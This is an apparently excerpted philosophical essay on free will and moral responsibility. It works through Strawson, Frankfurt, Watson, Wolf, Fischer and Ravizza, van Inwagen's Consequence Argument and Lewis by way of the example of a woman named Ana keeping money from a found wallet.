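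Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that would make it at least intelligible that some people could justly suffer torment in hell and others enjoy bliss in heaven. Understanding the idea doesn't require believing in either place. He also puts it more soberly in the encyclopedia article, where he says that such responsibility exists only if punishment and reward can be fair without any practical justification. This is close to what other philosophers call basic desert. If his argument is sound, it is ultimately no more just to punish people for their actions than for the colour of their hair.

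None of the seven steps mentions determinism. If a random event in Ana's brain had made her tougher, she would not be responsible for that event either. Strawson uses this point against the libertarian Robert Kane, who holds that we make ourselves through difficult choices, such as those between duty and desire. Kane thinks that we make an effort of will in such cases and that nothing determines its outcome in advance. Strawson replies that the effort comes partly from the character we already have, and that the rest is chance. If the effort turns out well, he asks, "why am I not merely lucky?"

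Some libertarians hold instead that the self stands apart from its own character and decides in the light of what the character urges. Strawson replies that this self, too, must decide as it does because of how it is, unless chance comes into it, so we would have to ask whether it is responsible for being that way. (Libertarians who treat the person, rather than any event, as the cause of a decision have more to say about this.)

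Hard determinists can welcome Strawson's conclusion, but if they rely on his argument, determinism is no longer the reason Ana is not responsible.

Compatibilists reject the second step, in which Strawson infers that responsibility for an action requires responsibility for the character behind it. Abilities often arise from things that lack them. A child can learn to read without having chosen to be the kind of child who learns. A compatibilist can say that people become responsible in a similar way, by coming to understand reasons and act on them. Strawson would accept that people develop these abilities and that having them is a weaker kind of responsibility. But he denies that having them could make it just to punish someone for its own sake, since having them is also a matter of luck.

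So much depends on whether the second step is as obvious as it looks. Strawson reports that the Basic Argument convinced almost all the students he had discussed it with, and that only two had rejected it in fifteen years. He admits, though, that the conviction fades outside the classroom. He imagines someone going to buy a cake with their last ten-pound note and meeting a person with an Oxfam collecting tin on the steps of the shop. Even someone who accepts the argument will feel entirely free and responsible in choosing between buying the cake and giving the money to Oxfam.

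Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that common sense pulls both ways on whether responsibility requires self-creation, and that this weakens Strawson's case. Kant noticed one of the contrary judgments. Some children, he wrote, show such early wickedness, despite an education that has done others good, that people take them for born villains. Yet people blame them as much as anyone else. A compatibilist could use this as evidence that we do not really require people to have made themselves. (Kant drew the opposite conclusion, that such children must somehow have chosen their characters.)

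### How Kant and James avoid hard determinism

Kant's explanation of how anyone could choose a character depends on his theory of time. He thought that time belongs to the way things appear to us, not to things as they are in themselves. As an event in time, a theft is fully determined, and if we knew enough about the thief, we could predict it as reliably as an eclipse. But the thief as he is in himself is not in time, so he has no past to determine him, and he can be the free cause of his whole character. Kleingeld compares this to a black-and-white television. Whatever appears on the screen will be black, white or grey because of how the set works, but we can still think that the flower in front of the camera is red.

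According to Pereboom, Kant claimed only that the idea of this freedom contains no contradiction, and that our need to think of ourselves as morally obliged justifies us in believing we have it; he did not claim to have proved that we do. Kleingeld reports that most scholars think his solution fails, because it is hard to see how a thief could have acted differently in a world where every event is predetermined. She defends Kant, arguing that he understood freedom as the opposite of domination, not of determinism. Kant also claimed that each person creates their own character, which Strawson cites as an unusually clear acceptance of the demand for self-creation. But placing that act of creation outside time does not explain what guided it.

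Kant also refused to place freedom in gaps in the laws of nature, since a person whose actions escaped those laws would be at the mercy of "blind chance". James accepted chance. He said that calling an event a matter of chance means only that other things did not guarantee it, and that the event may still be entirely sensible. He compared soft determinists to someone who frees a caged bird but keeps a string tied to its leg.

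On James's view, if we could replay the minute at the bus stop, Ana might leave the money where it was. That would give her the open alternative that he thought blame and regret require. But her debt, her character and her thoughts up to the moment of decision would be the same both times, so none of them could explain why she was honest one time and not the other. James admitted that "chance" is "a word of *impotence*", and that those who use it in place of "freedom" give up any pretence of controlling the things they call free.

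## Which mental causes compatibilists count as freedom

Compatibilists want Ana to have the control over her act that James admitted chance could not give her, and they look for it in how her mind produced the act. But they do not think that every mental cause makes an act free. *No Freedom*, a textbook chapter arguing that nobody ever acts freely, criticises the principle that you act freely whenever you do what you have decided to do. Compatibilists have their own reasons to reject this principle, since people also decide to hand over a purse at gunpoint, or to run from something they are hallucinating. Since the seventeenth century, compatibilists have tried to say which mental causes make an action free, revising their accounts when they found cases the old ones got wrong.

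### Doing what one wants

Thomas Hobbes called people free when they can act or refrain as they choose, without external obstacles. A century later, David Hume defined liberty as a power of acting or not acting "according to the determination of the will", and said that everyone who is not a prisoner in chains has it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* quotes both definitions and counts both men as compatibilists, because a person whose desires have causes can still do what she wants. On this view, Ana acted freely because she wanted the money, nothing stopped her from taking it, and she would have left it if she had wanted to.

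An armed robber can coerce his victim without physically restraining him, so the definition of freedom needs to cover more than physical obstacles. A. J. Ayer (1954), in *Freedom and Necessity*, argued that the opposite of freedom is constraint, and that constraint is only one kind of cause. A robber constrains his victim by making refusal so dangerous that no reasonable person would refuse. A person may also be so much under someone else's control that he obeys out of habit, without deciding anything. A kleptomaniac is in a similar condition, though nobody is giving him orders. Either he does not decide whether to steal or his decision has no effect: "Whatever he resolved to do, he would steal all the same." An ordinary thief who resolved not to steal could stop himself. In effect, Ayer treats kleptomania as a case of bypassing.

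Ayer then considers the objection that if earlier causes determined the ordinary thief's decision, he is no freer than the kleptomaniac. The opponent argues that all causes necessitate their effects, so it seems arbitrary to say that some of them leave us free. Ayer answers that a cause does not force its effect to happen. To call one event the cause of another is to say that events of the second kind regularly follow events of the first. If a psychoanalyst traces a man's behaviour to something he suffered as a child, we learn that people with such childhoods tend to behave like this, not that anything is compelling him. Ayer thinks we feel otherwise because we picture causes as people giving orders.

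A hard determinist can give up that picture without weakening the source argument, which does not need the word "cause" and works even if causation is only regularity. Hard determinists can also agree that Ana's decision moved her hand, while the kleptomaniac's decisions have no effect on the stealing. In their view, Ayer has found a real difference between two thieves whose actions are both determined, and has called one of them free. Ayer could reply that he uses "free" in its ordinary sense. He criticises philosophers who define freedom as the consciousness of necessity, arguing that one might as well prove that horses have wings by using "horse" to mean "sparrow". The appeal to ordinary usage partly answers James's charge of evasion, but it does not show that freedom in the ordinary sense is enough for basic desert.

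Other compatibilists objected that the account counts some people as free who plainly are not. Ayer's description fits a kleptomaniac whose hand would move whatever he decided, but a compulsive shoplifter might choose his shop with care and wait for the assistant to turn away. He does what he wants and nobody forces him, so he is free by Hobbes's definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on compatibilism gives a similar case, in which someone with a psychosis does exactly as she wants while hallucinating and meets no obstacle. If she took the notes from the wallet because a voice told her that they were poisoning the owner, her decision would move her hand just as Ana's did. Hobbes and Ayer ask whether a person's desire or decision takes effect, but the problem in both these cases is how the person came to have the desire or make the decision.

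### Wanting to be moved by a desire

The shoplifter may hate his urge to steal. Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, based an account of free will on such attitudes towards one's own desires. He calls a desire to do something, such as take a drug, a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug in order to understand them better, without wanting the craving to make him take it. People have a second-order volition when they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that actually moves a person, and says that people have free will when they are free to have the will they want.

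Frankfurt illustrates this with three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict wants both to take it and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. He fights his craving and always loses. Frankfurt thinks this man can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own, even though it is one of his desires.

The second addict is what Frankfurt calls a wanton. He may feel the same conflict and be clever about getting the drug, but he does not care which of his desires moves him. Animals and very young children are wantons too. Frankfurt does not count wantons as persons, because they have no view about what their will should be.

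The third addict is delighted with his addiction, and if the craving began to fade he would try to revive it. His will is not free, because the craving would move him whether he approved of it or not. But Frankfurt says that he takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it, since he has made this will his own. (Frankfurt had already argued, in 1969, that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise.)

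The account deals well with the shoplifter who hates his urge, but Ana's case is harder. She wanted to be a person who gives things back, which seems to mean she wanted her honest desire to win. But then she told herself that the owner could spare the money, and at that point she seems to have sided with her desire to keep it. If she had still wanted her honesty to win as she took the money, she would have had something in common with the unwilling addict.

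In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) asked why a second-order desire should have any special authority. He argued that adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. A person could be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of them prevailed. Suppose the unwilling addict's wish to be rid of his craving is left over from a strict childhood, and he now finds it rather embarrassing. If the wish represents what he really wants only when he has a third-order desire in its favour, then that desire would need a fourth-order desire to support it.

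Frankfurt had anticipated this, saying that a person can end the series by identifying "decisively" with a desire, and that the commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders. Someone who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work need not ask whether he wants to want this. Watson replied that stopping there is arbitrary unless something gives the commitment its authority, and that if commitment is what matters, the orders of desire are irrelevant. He added that when people deliberate, they usually ask which action is most worth doing, and seldom which desire they want to be moved by. Ana, for example, thought about the owner and the lender and hardly at all about her own desires.

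Frankfurt considered his theory neutral about determinism, and saw nothing incoherent in the idea that forces beyond anyone's control determine who has free will and who does not. Hard determinists agree that this is coherent, but ask why anyone should deserve blame for being in one group. If Ana approved of her desire for the money, her approval had causes in a childhood she did not choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that the drug itself may have produced the third addict's approval of his craving, in which case his approval hardly seems to make the craving more his own. A defender of Frankfurt could say that the drug has damaged the addict's judgment, whereas an ordinary upbringing does not. That reply is sensible, but it relies on how well the addict can judge, and Frankfurt's theory places no conditions on that.

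### Acting on what one values

Watson's own account centres on judgment. He takes from Plato the idea that we use reason not only to work out how to get what we want but also to judge what is good, and that judging something good already involves some desire for it. But we can also desire things we do not think good at all. In Watson's examples, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The mother sees no value in drowning the child, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

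Such desires can be lasting as well as sudden. Watson describes a man who believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no reason to act on them, however long they last. He differs from someone who chooses celibacy but thinks he is giving up something good.

For Watson, a person's values are the principles and aims that he would say, in a cool and honest moment, make for a good and defensible life. An action is unfree when another of the person's desires keeps him from doing what he values most. Watson presents this as a repair of the old view that freedom is the ability to get what one wants. He thinks that view was right as long as "what one wants" can mean what one values most and the obstacle can be inside the person.

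This also gives him an answer to the problem about higher orders. People can always disown a desire, but they can reject some of their values only by relying on others. Someone who rejected all their values at once would have no point of view from which to do so.

Watson was partly answering the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had asked what reason we could have, if determinism is true, for holding most people responsible but not kleptomaniacs and other "compulsive choosers". Watson replied that the kleptomaniac seems unfree because his urges move him independently of what he values, not because they are determined, and that he would be no freer if they arose at random.

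That reply weakens a common argument for hard determinism, which generalises from cases of compulsion. In his introduction to *Free Will*, a collection he edited in 1982, Watson discusses John Hospers, who described people driven by motives that only psychoanalysis could uncover and concluded that they were unfree because their behaviour was determined. But these people also had no conscious access to their motives, which could be the real reason they seem unfree.

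Watson imagines a member of a nudist club who stays dressed at dinner. Citing determinism in his defence would be a joke, but a phobia about undressing would be a serious defence. Incompatibilists can say that the phobia excuses him because it is a cause he does not control, and that if determinism is true, all behaviour has such causes. Watson doubts that our reactions to phobias support this. We have few if any truly deterministic explanations of what people do, so we have little experience of responding to one.

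Hard determinists are therefore better off not claiming that determinism would make us all like kleptomaniacs. They can accept Watson's account of what is wrong with the kleptomaniac and return to the source argument, which does not involve compulsion. Ana did not control how she came to have her values, just as the kleptomaniac did not control how he came to have his urges. She may be better off acting on her values than he is acting on his urges, but hard determinists see no reason why that should make her deserve to suffer for what she did.

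Watson's account also has trouble with ordinary temptation. Ana knew taking the money was wrong. Suppose that in a cool moment she would say returning the wallet was the best thing to do, all things considered. Watson notes that some desires "colour" a person's judgment only while they last, and Ana's thought that the owner could spare 300 euros may be an example. If so, her desire moved her against her real values, which is how Watson describes the kleptomaniac. But most people think we can fairly blame someone for giving in to temptation. Watson admits in a footnote that his distinction does not separate weakness of will from compulsion.

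Watson could say that Ana was able to act on her values but failed to, whereas the kleptomaniac cannot act on his. This is plausible, and Watson does say that a free agent has the capacity to turn values into action. But we cannot tell whether someone has this capacity just by comparing what they valued with what they did, because Ana and the kleptomaniac both acted against their values.

### JoJo and the ability to see what is good

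On both Frankfurt's and Watson's theories, people are responsible for an action when it expresses who they really are. The American philosopher Susan Wolf called this the "deep-self view" and later the "Real Self View". She thought the two theories shared a deeper fault, which is that a person might not be responsible for his real self.

Sider's *Wolf on Freedom* quotes Wolf's best-known example, JoJo, the favourite son of a small country's sadistic dictator. JoJo receives a special education, spends his days watching his father at work, and comes to share his father's values. As an adult he sends people to prison, to torture chambers or to their deaths on a whim. Nobody coerces him, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers yes without hesitation. He has the will he wants and acts on what he values, yet Wolf thinks it "dubious at best" that he is responsible,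 because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently.

Wolf denies that JoJo would be responsible only if he had created his own deepest self, since nobody meets that condition. Even the "I" that steps back from the values my parents and teachers gave me is, she says, their product. She argues that some of the things responsibility requires are not forms of control, and that "we may need simply to be a certain way". In her view, JoJo lacks sanity, which she defines as the minimum ability to recognise and appreciate the world for what it is, in matters of value as well as fact. JoJo lacks this ability in matters of value, and the hallucinating thief lacks it in matters of fact. Sider reports that Wolf accepts that her account also reduces the responsibility of slaveowners in the 1850s and Nazis in the 1930s, whose societies strongly encouraged them to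 act as they did.

In *Freedom within Reason* (1990), Wolf describes the freedom that responsibility needs as the ability to act "in accordance with the True and the Good", that is, to do the right thing for the right reasons. *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, Fischer and Ravizza's (1992) review of the book, sets out her case against requiring more than this. She argues that a self undetermined by anything outside it would have to be able to choose on no basis even when it had a good one. Wolf cannot see why anyone would want the power to act against every reason they have, or why having it would make them more responsible.

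Her view treats praise and blame differently. Someone who does the right thing for the right reasons can deserve praise even if she could not have done anything else, because she has used the ability that matters. Someone who does wrong deserves blame only if she could have done right. Fischer and Ravizza argue that this asymmetry does not hold across a wider range of examples.

It also leaves Wolf closer to the hard determinists than other compatibilists are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she thinks that people can deserve blame in a physically determined world only because physical determinism does not imply psychological determinism. If Ana's own psychology left her unable to do anything but keep the money, Wolf would excuse her.

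It is uncertain how much the JoJo example shows, because Wolf relies on what she takes to be our untutored reaction to him. In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, Faraci and Shoemaker compared her claim with experimental data on how people judge JoJo and found that the data did not seem to support it. *Bringing the deep self back to the racecourse* accepts the example and adds that deep-self views also make the opposite mistake, failing to count some people as responsible who are. Ana's weakness of will raised this second problem.

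Hard determinists can agree with Wolf that JoJo is not responsible and ask why the same is not true of everyone. If his childhood excuses him because he could not control it, then everyone is excused, since no one controls their childhood. Wolf would answer that JoJo's childhood excuses him because it left him without an ability that other people have. As Sider points out, this means that a bad upbringing took away JoJo's freedom, while an equally thorough upbringing in the right values would have left him free. It seems strange that the content of the lessons should make this difference, though less so if freedom is something like knowing arithmetic, which a pupil gets from good teaching and not from bad, and cannot get by choosing to have it. But children who learn arithmetic are lucky to have good teachers, and the hard determinist will say the same about people who can tell right from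 wrong.

### Responding to reasons

Wolf's account depends on an ability to find out what is truly good. *Responsibility and Control* (1998), by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, relies on a more ordinary ability, responding to reasons. They ask what process, or "mechanism", led to an action, and what that mechanism would have led to if the reasons had been different. Ana's mechanism was ordinary deliberation, though in other cases the mechanism might be an irresistible urge.

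The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a hypothetical example in which the musician Frank Zappa is playing the banjo. We can tell that he is responding to reasons partly because he would have put the banjo down if Jimi Hendrix had walked in and asked him to play the guitar instead.

The mechanism behind an action can be sensitive to reasons even when the person would have done the same thing whatever her reasons. Ana would have taken the money however strong her reasons against it, because the spasm would have closed her fingers if she had decided to leave the notes. But her deliberation actually moved her hand, and it was still sensitive to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza therefore set aside anything that would have come into play only if she had been about to do something else, and ask how her deliberation would have worked without it.

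Fischer and Ravizza also had to decide how responsive a mechanism must be. A strongly responsive one would lead the person to act differently whenever there was sufficient reason to. They say that responsibility cannot require this. If it did, nobody who gave in to temptation would be responsible. A weakly responsive mechanism needs to respond to a sufficient reason in only one possible situation. That requirement is too weak, because it would count a thief as responsible even if he would leave a purse alone only if he thought that green purses belonged to wizards and this one was green.

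The standard they settled on, moderate reasons-responsiveness, has two parts, which *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) calls regular receptivity and weak reactivity:

- The mechanism recognises reasons in a regular way, so that the reasons it would and would not pick up form a pattern we can understand. Someone who would see a reward of 400 euros as a good reason to return a wallet, but not a reward of 500, would fail this test.
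- The mechanism reacts to at least some reasons. In at least one possible situation, there is sufficient reason to do something else, and the mechanism leads the person to do it for that reason.

The mechanism must also be the person's own. As *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018) explains, people make a kind of mechanism their own by "taking responsibility" for it, which means coming to see themselves as the agents of the behaviour it produces. Someone who acts from a moderately responsive mechanism of their own has what Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control. They hold that this is the control moral responsibility requires, and that people can have it even if they could not have done otherwise.

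Suppose a compulsive thief called Ben finds the same wallet under the same bench. He does not need the money, but the urge comes over him as soon as he sees the notes, and he takes them. To apply the test, we change Ana's and Ben's reasons and ask what each would have done.

| What is different | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Another passenger is watching | Sees that she may be caught, and leaves the notes | Sees that he may be caught, and takes them |
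| The card offers 400 euros for the wallet with its contents | Sees that she would gain by returning it, and returns it | Sees that he would gain by returning it, and takes the notes |
| A prescription in the wallet shows that the owner needs the money for medicine | Sees that this makes the theft worse, and may or may not go through with it | Sees that this makes the theft worse, and takes the notes |

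Ana's deliberation passes because it recognizes all three reasons, in a pattern that makes sense, and reacts to at least two of them. She might have ignored the owner's need, but her deliberation still passes because Fischer and Ravizza require much less for reacting to reasons than for recognizing them. They hold that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to others, so if a witness could have stopped Ana, the thought of the owner's illness could have stopped her too. This explains how they can blame her for giving in to temptation, which was hard to do on Watson's account.

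The mechanism is also hers. As a child she presumably learned, as most children do, that other people would hold her accountable for her choices, and she came to think of those choices as her own doing.

Ben recognises the same reasons but reacts to none of them, so he fails, although his desire is as effective as Ana's. The thief who hears voices fails earlier, at recognising reasons. If she believes that the notes are poisoning the owner, she will miss ordinary reasons for leaving them alone, or see reasons where there are none. The account therefore handles both of the cases that troubled Hobbes and Ayer, and it explains why they are different. On this account, Ben's approval of his urge also changes nothing unless it helps to produce the theft. Frankfurt would have had to say that Ben steals freely if he is as pleased with his condition as the willing addict is.

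The test's weakest point is how little reaction it requires. Suppose Ben would leave the notes if the bus shelter were on fire. The fire is a sufficient reason to do something else, and he would react to it, so he seems to pass after all. But running from a fire hardly shows that he could have resisted his urge on an ordinary afternoon. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* reports that the philosopher Alfred Mele objected to this part of the account, arguing that weak reactivity is not enough.

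Fischer and Ravizza can reply that the fire would set off a different mechanism, such as panic, and that the urge itself would still be unresponsive. This reply requires a way to tell mechanisms apart without first deciding whom we want to blame. Panic is easy enough to distinguish from the urge. But if a witness frightened Ana into leaving the money, someone could say that her fear was also a new mechanism, and then her reaction to the witness would no longer be evidence about the deliberation that led her to steal.

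A hard determinist can accept every entry in the table and still regard responsiveness to reasons as a more complicated way of being determined. Each entry describes what would have happened if the reasons had been different, but they were not. On this view, given Ana's reasons and state of mind, only one outcome was possible. Her deliberation would have responded to a witness but did not respond to the owner's distress, and she had no more control over where that pattern came from than Ben had over where his urge came from.

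The difference between Ana and Ben still matters to a hard determinist. D'Holbach valued punishment for its effect on people's decisions, and on that view it makes sense to threaten people like Ana with punishment, because they respond to reasons. Threatening Ben would be useless, and he needs treatment instead. Compatibilists say that Ana's sensitivity to reasons makes her deserve blame, while hard determinists say only that it makes blaming her useful.

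## Whether a determined person could have done otherwise

Ana would have left the notes if another passenger had been watching. This leaves open whether she could have left them with nobody watching and her debt and thoughts exactly the same. James held that blame makes sense only if the wrongdoer could have done the right thing. Compatibilists who agree with him have to show that a determined person can still be able to do something other than what her mental causes lead her to do.

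### If she had wanted to

On Hume and Ayer's conditional analysis, "Ana could have left the notes" means that she would have left them if she had wanted to (or chosen to, or decided to). This is true of Ana, and determinism does not make it false, because determinism allows that a different past would have led to a different future. The analysis also usefully distinguishes what depended on Ana's wants from what did not. She would have put the wallet back untouched if she had wanted to, but the bus would still have been late even if she had wanted it to be on time.

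The analysis gives the wrong result for people who cannot want the alternative. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on compatibilism, Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who does not know this, lets her choose between a blond Labrador puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. If she had wanted to pick up the blond one, she would have, because she would not then have had her condition. The analysis therefore wrongly implies that she could have picked up the blond one.

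A compatibilist might add that the person must also have been able to want the alternative. But if "able to want" means "would have wanted it if she had wanted to want it", we can describe another case like Danielle's, in which the person cannot have that further want.

Danielle's inability doesn't depend on determinism, since she would be just as unable to pick up the blond puppy in a world full of chance. Her case refutes a definition of ability but leaves open whether determinism takes the ability away. Also, unlike Danielle, Ana had already felt some desire to return the wallet. Still, compatibilists can no longer prove that Ana had an alternative just by pointing out what she would have done if she had wanted to.

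How a choice felt to a person doesn't reliably show whether she could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes Fred, who feels able to resist a cigarette when his craving is in fact too strong. His sister Fanny feels too weak to resist and smokes, though with a bit of effort she would have held out.

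### The Consequence Argument

The best-known argument that determined people have no alternatives is van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and of events in the remote past. What happened before we were born is not up to us, and neither are the laws. So the consequences of these things, including our own acts, are not up to us either.

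In one of van Inwagen's formal versions, Np means that p is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p is true. The sign □ means "it is logically necessary that", and p → q means "if p, then q". He uses two rules:

- Alpha: from □p, infer Np. Nobody has a choice about what is logically necessary.
- Beta: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq. For example, if nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, or about whether life on earth ends if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether life on earth ends.

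As in van Inwagen's example of the judge, P₀ describes the world in the distant past (here, before there were any people) and L is all the laws of nature. Let P be "Ana's hand closes on the notes".

| Step | In symbols | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □((P₀ & L) → P) | The distant past and the laws together entail that her hand closes | Determinism |
| 2 | □(P₀ → (L → P)) | The distant past entails that, if the laws hold, her hand closes | Step 1, rearranged |
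| 3 | N(P₀ → (L → P)) | Nobody has a choice about whether step 2's conditional is true | Step 2 and Alpha |
| 4 | NP₀ | Nobody has a choice about the distant past | Premise |
| 5 | N(L → P) | Nobody has a choice about whether her hand closes if the laws hold | Steps 3 and 4, and Beta |
| 6 | NL | Nobody has a choice about the laws | Premise |
| 7 | NP | Nobody has a choice about whether her hand closes | Steps 5 and 6, and Beta |

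P can also describe a mental event. If we replace it with "Ana decides to keep the money" or "Ana tells herself that the owner can spare it", every step of the argument works as before. A compatibilist therefore cannot concede that Ana was unable to move differently but claim that she could have decided differently.

Yet the argument is consistent with all these mental causes having effects. Botting (2014), in *Consequence Arguments*, points out that an earlier brain state can be sufficient for an action while the person's intention is still necessary for it, as a later link in the same causal chain. Under Step 7, Ana can still have made a choice that moved her hand, but neither she nor anyone else could have made things go differently.

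Van Inwagen's argument can look like fatalism, but it avoids the fatalists' mistake. Fatalists reason that, necessarily, if it is true that it will rain tomorrow, it will rain; it is true that it will rain; so the rain is necessary. This doesn't follow, because only the "if" statement is necessary. Van Inwagen adds the premise that nobody has a choice about the past or the laws of nature, and uses Beta to infer that Ana has no choice about her act.

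In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta is invalid. Together with Alpha, it implies the false principle that if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about whether both are true. Suppose Ana has a fair coin that she could toss but doesn't. The coin does not land heads, and nobody has a choice about that, since nobody can make a fair coin land heads. Likewise, nobody has a choice about the fact that it does not land tails. But Ana has a choice about whether it lands neither way, because she could have tossed it.

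Van Inwagen accepted this and changed the meaning of N. He now calls a truth "untouchable" if no human being is, or ever has been, able to do anything such that, if they did it, that truth might be false. If Ana tossed the coin, it might land heads, so the truth that it does not land heads is not untouchable, and the counterexample fails. Van Inwagen had once been nearly certain of Beta and was less sure of the new rule, but Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, proved the new rule from the standard logic of statements about what would have happened. If p and "if p, then q" would each still be true whatever anyone did, then both would be true together whatever anyone did, and so would q.

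Anyone who wants to escape the conclusion must reject a premise. Botting discusses an objection by Joseph Keim Campbell, who points out that a drunk driver may have no choice about an imminent crash but may have had a choice earlier about drinking. Perhaps nobody ever had a choice about the distant past only because nobody existed then, and determinism does not guarantee that there was a time before anyone existed. This objection would help Kant's imagined being who had always existed, but it does not help Ana.

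### A different past or a different law

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incompatibilism, the American philosopher David Lewis found a better way to resist. If Ana had left the notes, either the distant past or the laws would have been different, because the actual past and laws entail that she took them. So if she was able to leave them, it seems that she was able to change the past or the laws, which is absurd. Lewis replied in 1981 that this runs together two claims about what Ana was able to do:

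- She was able to do something such that, if she had done it, the past or the laws would have been different.
- She was able to do something that would have caused the past or the laws to be different.

Only the claim about causing is absurd, and compatibilists need not make it. In Lewis's theory, when we ask what would have happened if Ana had left the notes, we keep the past as it was until shortly before her decision. We then suppose a slight departure from the actual laws, such as a few nerve cells firing that otherwise would not have, which leads her to decide differently. Her decision does not cause the departure, because the departure comes first. Other philosophers prefer to keep the laws exactly the same, in which case the past would have been at least slightly different all the way back to the Big Bang, but Ana would not have caused that difference either.

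We accept statements of this kind in ordinary life. We can say that if Ana had been home by six, the bus would have been on time, without thinking that her getting home would have made the bus run on time.

Incompatibilists can use the same example. Ana could not get home by six because the bus was late. They say that when an act would have required a different past, we conclude that the person could not do it. A compatibilist can answer that the late bus would have stopped Ana if she had tried to get home by six, but nothing would have stopped her if she had tried to leave the notes. The cases do differ in this way, but the answer relies on the same "if" that caused trouble in Danielle's case, and the incompatibilist will say that the past and the laws of nature ruled out her trying to leave the notes.

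In *Ginet's Principle*, van Inwagen (2025) still defends the stricter view. He argues that our freedom is only the freedom "to add to the given past", so any future open to us must branch off from a moment the actual world has already reached. This principle is hardest to reconcile with the compatibilist view that, if we had acted otherwise, the laws would have been the same and the past would have differed all the way back. On Lewis's account, the alternative future does branch off from the actual past but violates the actual laws.

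Lewis showed that a determined person could have the ordinary ability to do otherwise without having a magical ability to break the laws of nature. He did not show that determined people have this ordinary ability. Compatibilists need an account of what an ability is to show that they do.

### Abilities as dispositions

Kadri Vihvelin and other philosophers, sometimes called the new dispositionalists, think that abilities are dispositions or bundles of them. Fragility is a disposition, and a glass is fragile even if somebody wraps it well and it never breaks. Similarly, a person sitting in silence still has the ability to speak, and determinism gives us no reason to deny it. On this view, the ability to choose for reasons consists in dispositions to notice reasons, weigh them and act on the result. Ana had these dispositions at the bus stop and used them to reach a bad decision, just as someone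 who can add may still get a sum wrong.

This account handles Danielle's case better than the conditional analysis did. To find out whether a glass is fragile, we ask what would happen if we struck it as it is, without first imagining it made of steel. Likewise, we should ask how Danielle, still with her condition, would respond to reasons for picking up the blond puppy. She would not pick it up, so she lacks the ability to do so.

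One objection is that this is the wrong kind of ability. In an example from the Stanford entry on alternative possibilities, Wilderness Tim is stranded miles from any car. He still has the skill of driving, but he cannot drive now. Incompatibilists think that determinism leaves Ana in the same position, with the general ability to return a wallet but, given the past and the laws of nature, no way of using it on this occasion. Vihvelin's side can reply that Tim lacks a car, while Ana had the wallet in her hands, time to think and nobody stopping her, so the only thing that kept her from returning it was that she was going to decide against it.

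I think most people would accept that reply in everyday life, where "she could have given it back" means something like this.

 

Hard determinists can accept the everyday meaning of "could have done otherwise." They can still say that basic desert requires more than having the ability to do otherwise, because the past had already determined that Ana would not use hers.

### Alternatives for persons and for particles

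In a 2019 book, the philosopher Christian List allows that physics may be deterministic, but holds that "could have done otherwise" is a claim about persons, which we should assess in terms of beliefs, desires and options. Many different arrangements of particles could make up the same state of mind. Under the laws of physics, some of these arrangements may lead Ana to keep the notes, and others may lead her to return them. In that case her state of mind leaves both acts possible, although her exact physical state allows only one.

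Why Evolution Is True's *Once more* (2019), a hostile blog post, calls this view "frankly dualist". The charge is unfair, because List does not suppose that minds are independent of bodies. A stronger objection is that Ana's particles were in only one of those arrangements, and it led to the theft. Nobody had a choice about the physical past or the laws, these entail her physical state, and that state guarantees what she does as a person. List denies that we can mix the physical level with the level of persons in this way, because particles do not have options.

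Even if he is right about that, his alternatives exist only where a person's state of mind does not determine what she will do. If Ana's desires and her weighing of them left both acts open, then a difference among particles determined which one she did, and her reasons explain the outcome no better than they did on James's view.

### Frankfurt's standby intervener

Compatibilists who deny that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise can accept the Consequence Argument. *No Easy Compatibilism* calls them source compatibilists. Their view owes much to an argument by Frankfurt. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, Vihvelin ranks that argument among the most influential in contemporary philosophy.

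*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) begins with cases in which Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do something, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones is so frightened that he forgets his decision and acts from terror alone, we excuse him. But if he acts on his original reasons, and the threat plays no part even though it would have been enough to move him, we judge him as we would have without the threat.

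Someone might object that Jones could still have defied the threat. Frankfurt therefore brings in Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain act and can control Jones's brain. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, he will make Jones decide on the act and perform it. But Jones decides on the act by himself, so Black does nothing.

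In another version of the case, Black is at the bus stop and wants Ana to keep the money. The spasm would have closed her fingers and stopped her from returning the notes, but she could still have decided to return them. Black would prevent even that decision. Yet if he had stayed at home, Ana would have had the same thoughts and taken the notes for the same reasons. Frankfurt argues that a fact should carry no weight in our judgment of someone if it does nothing to explain why they acted.

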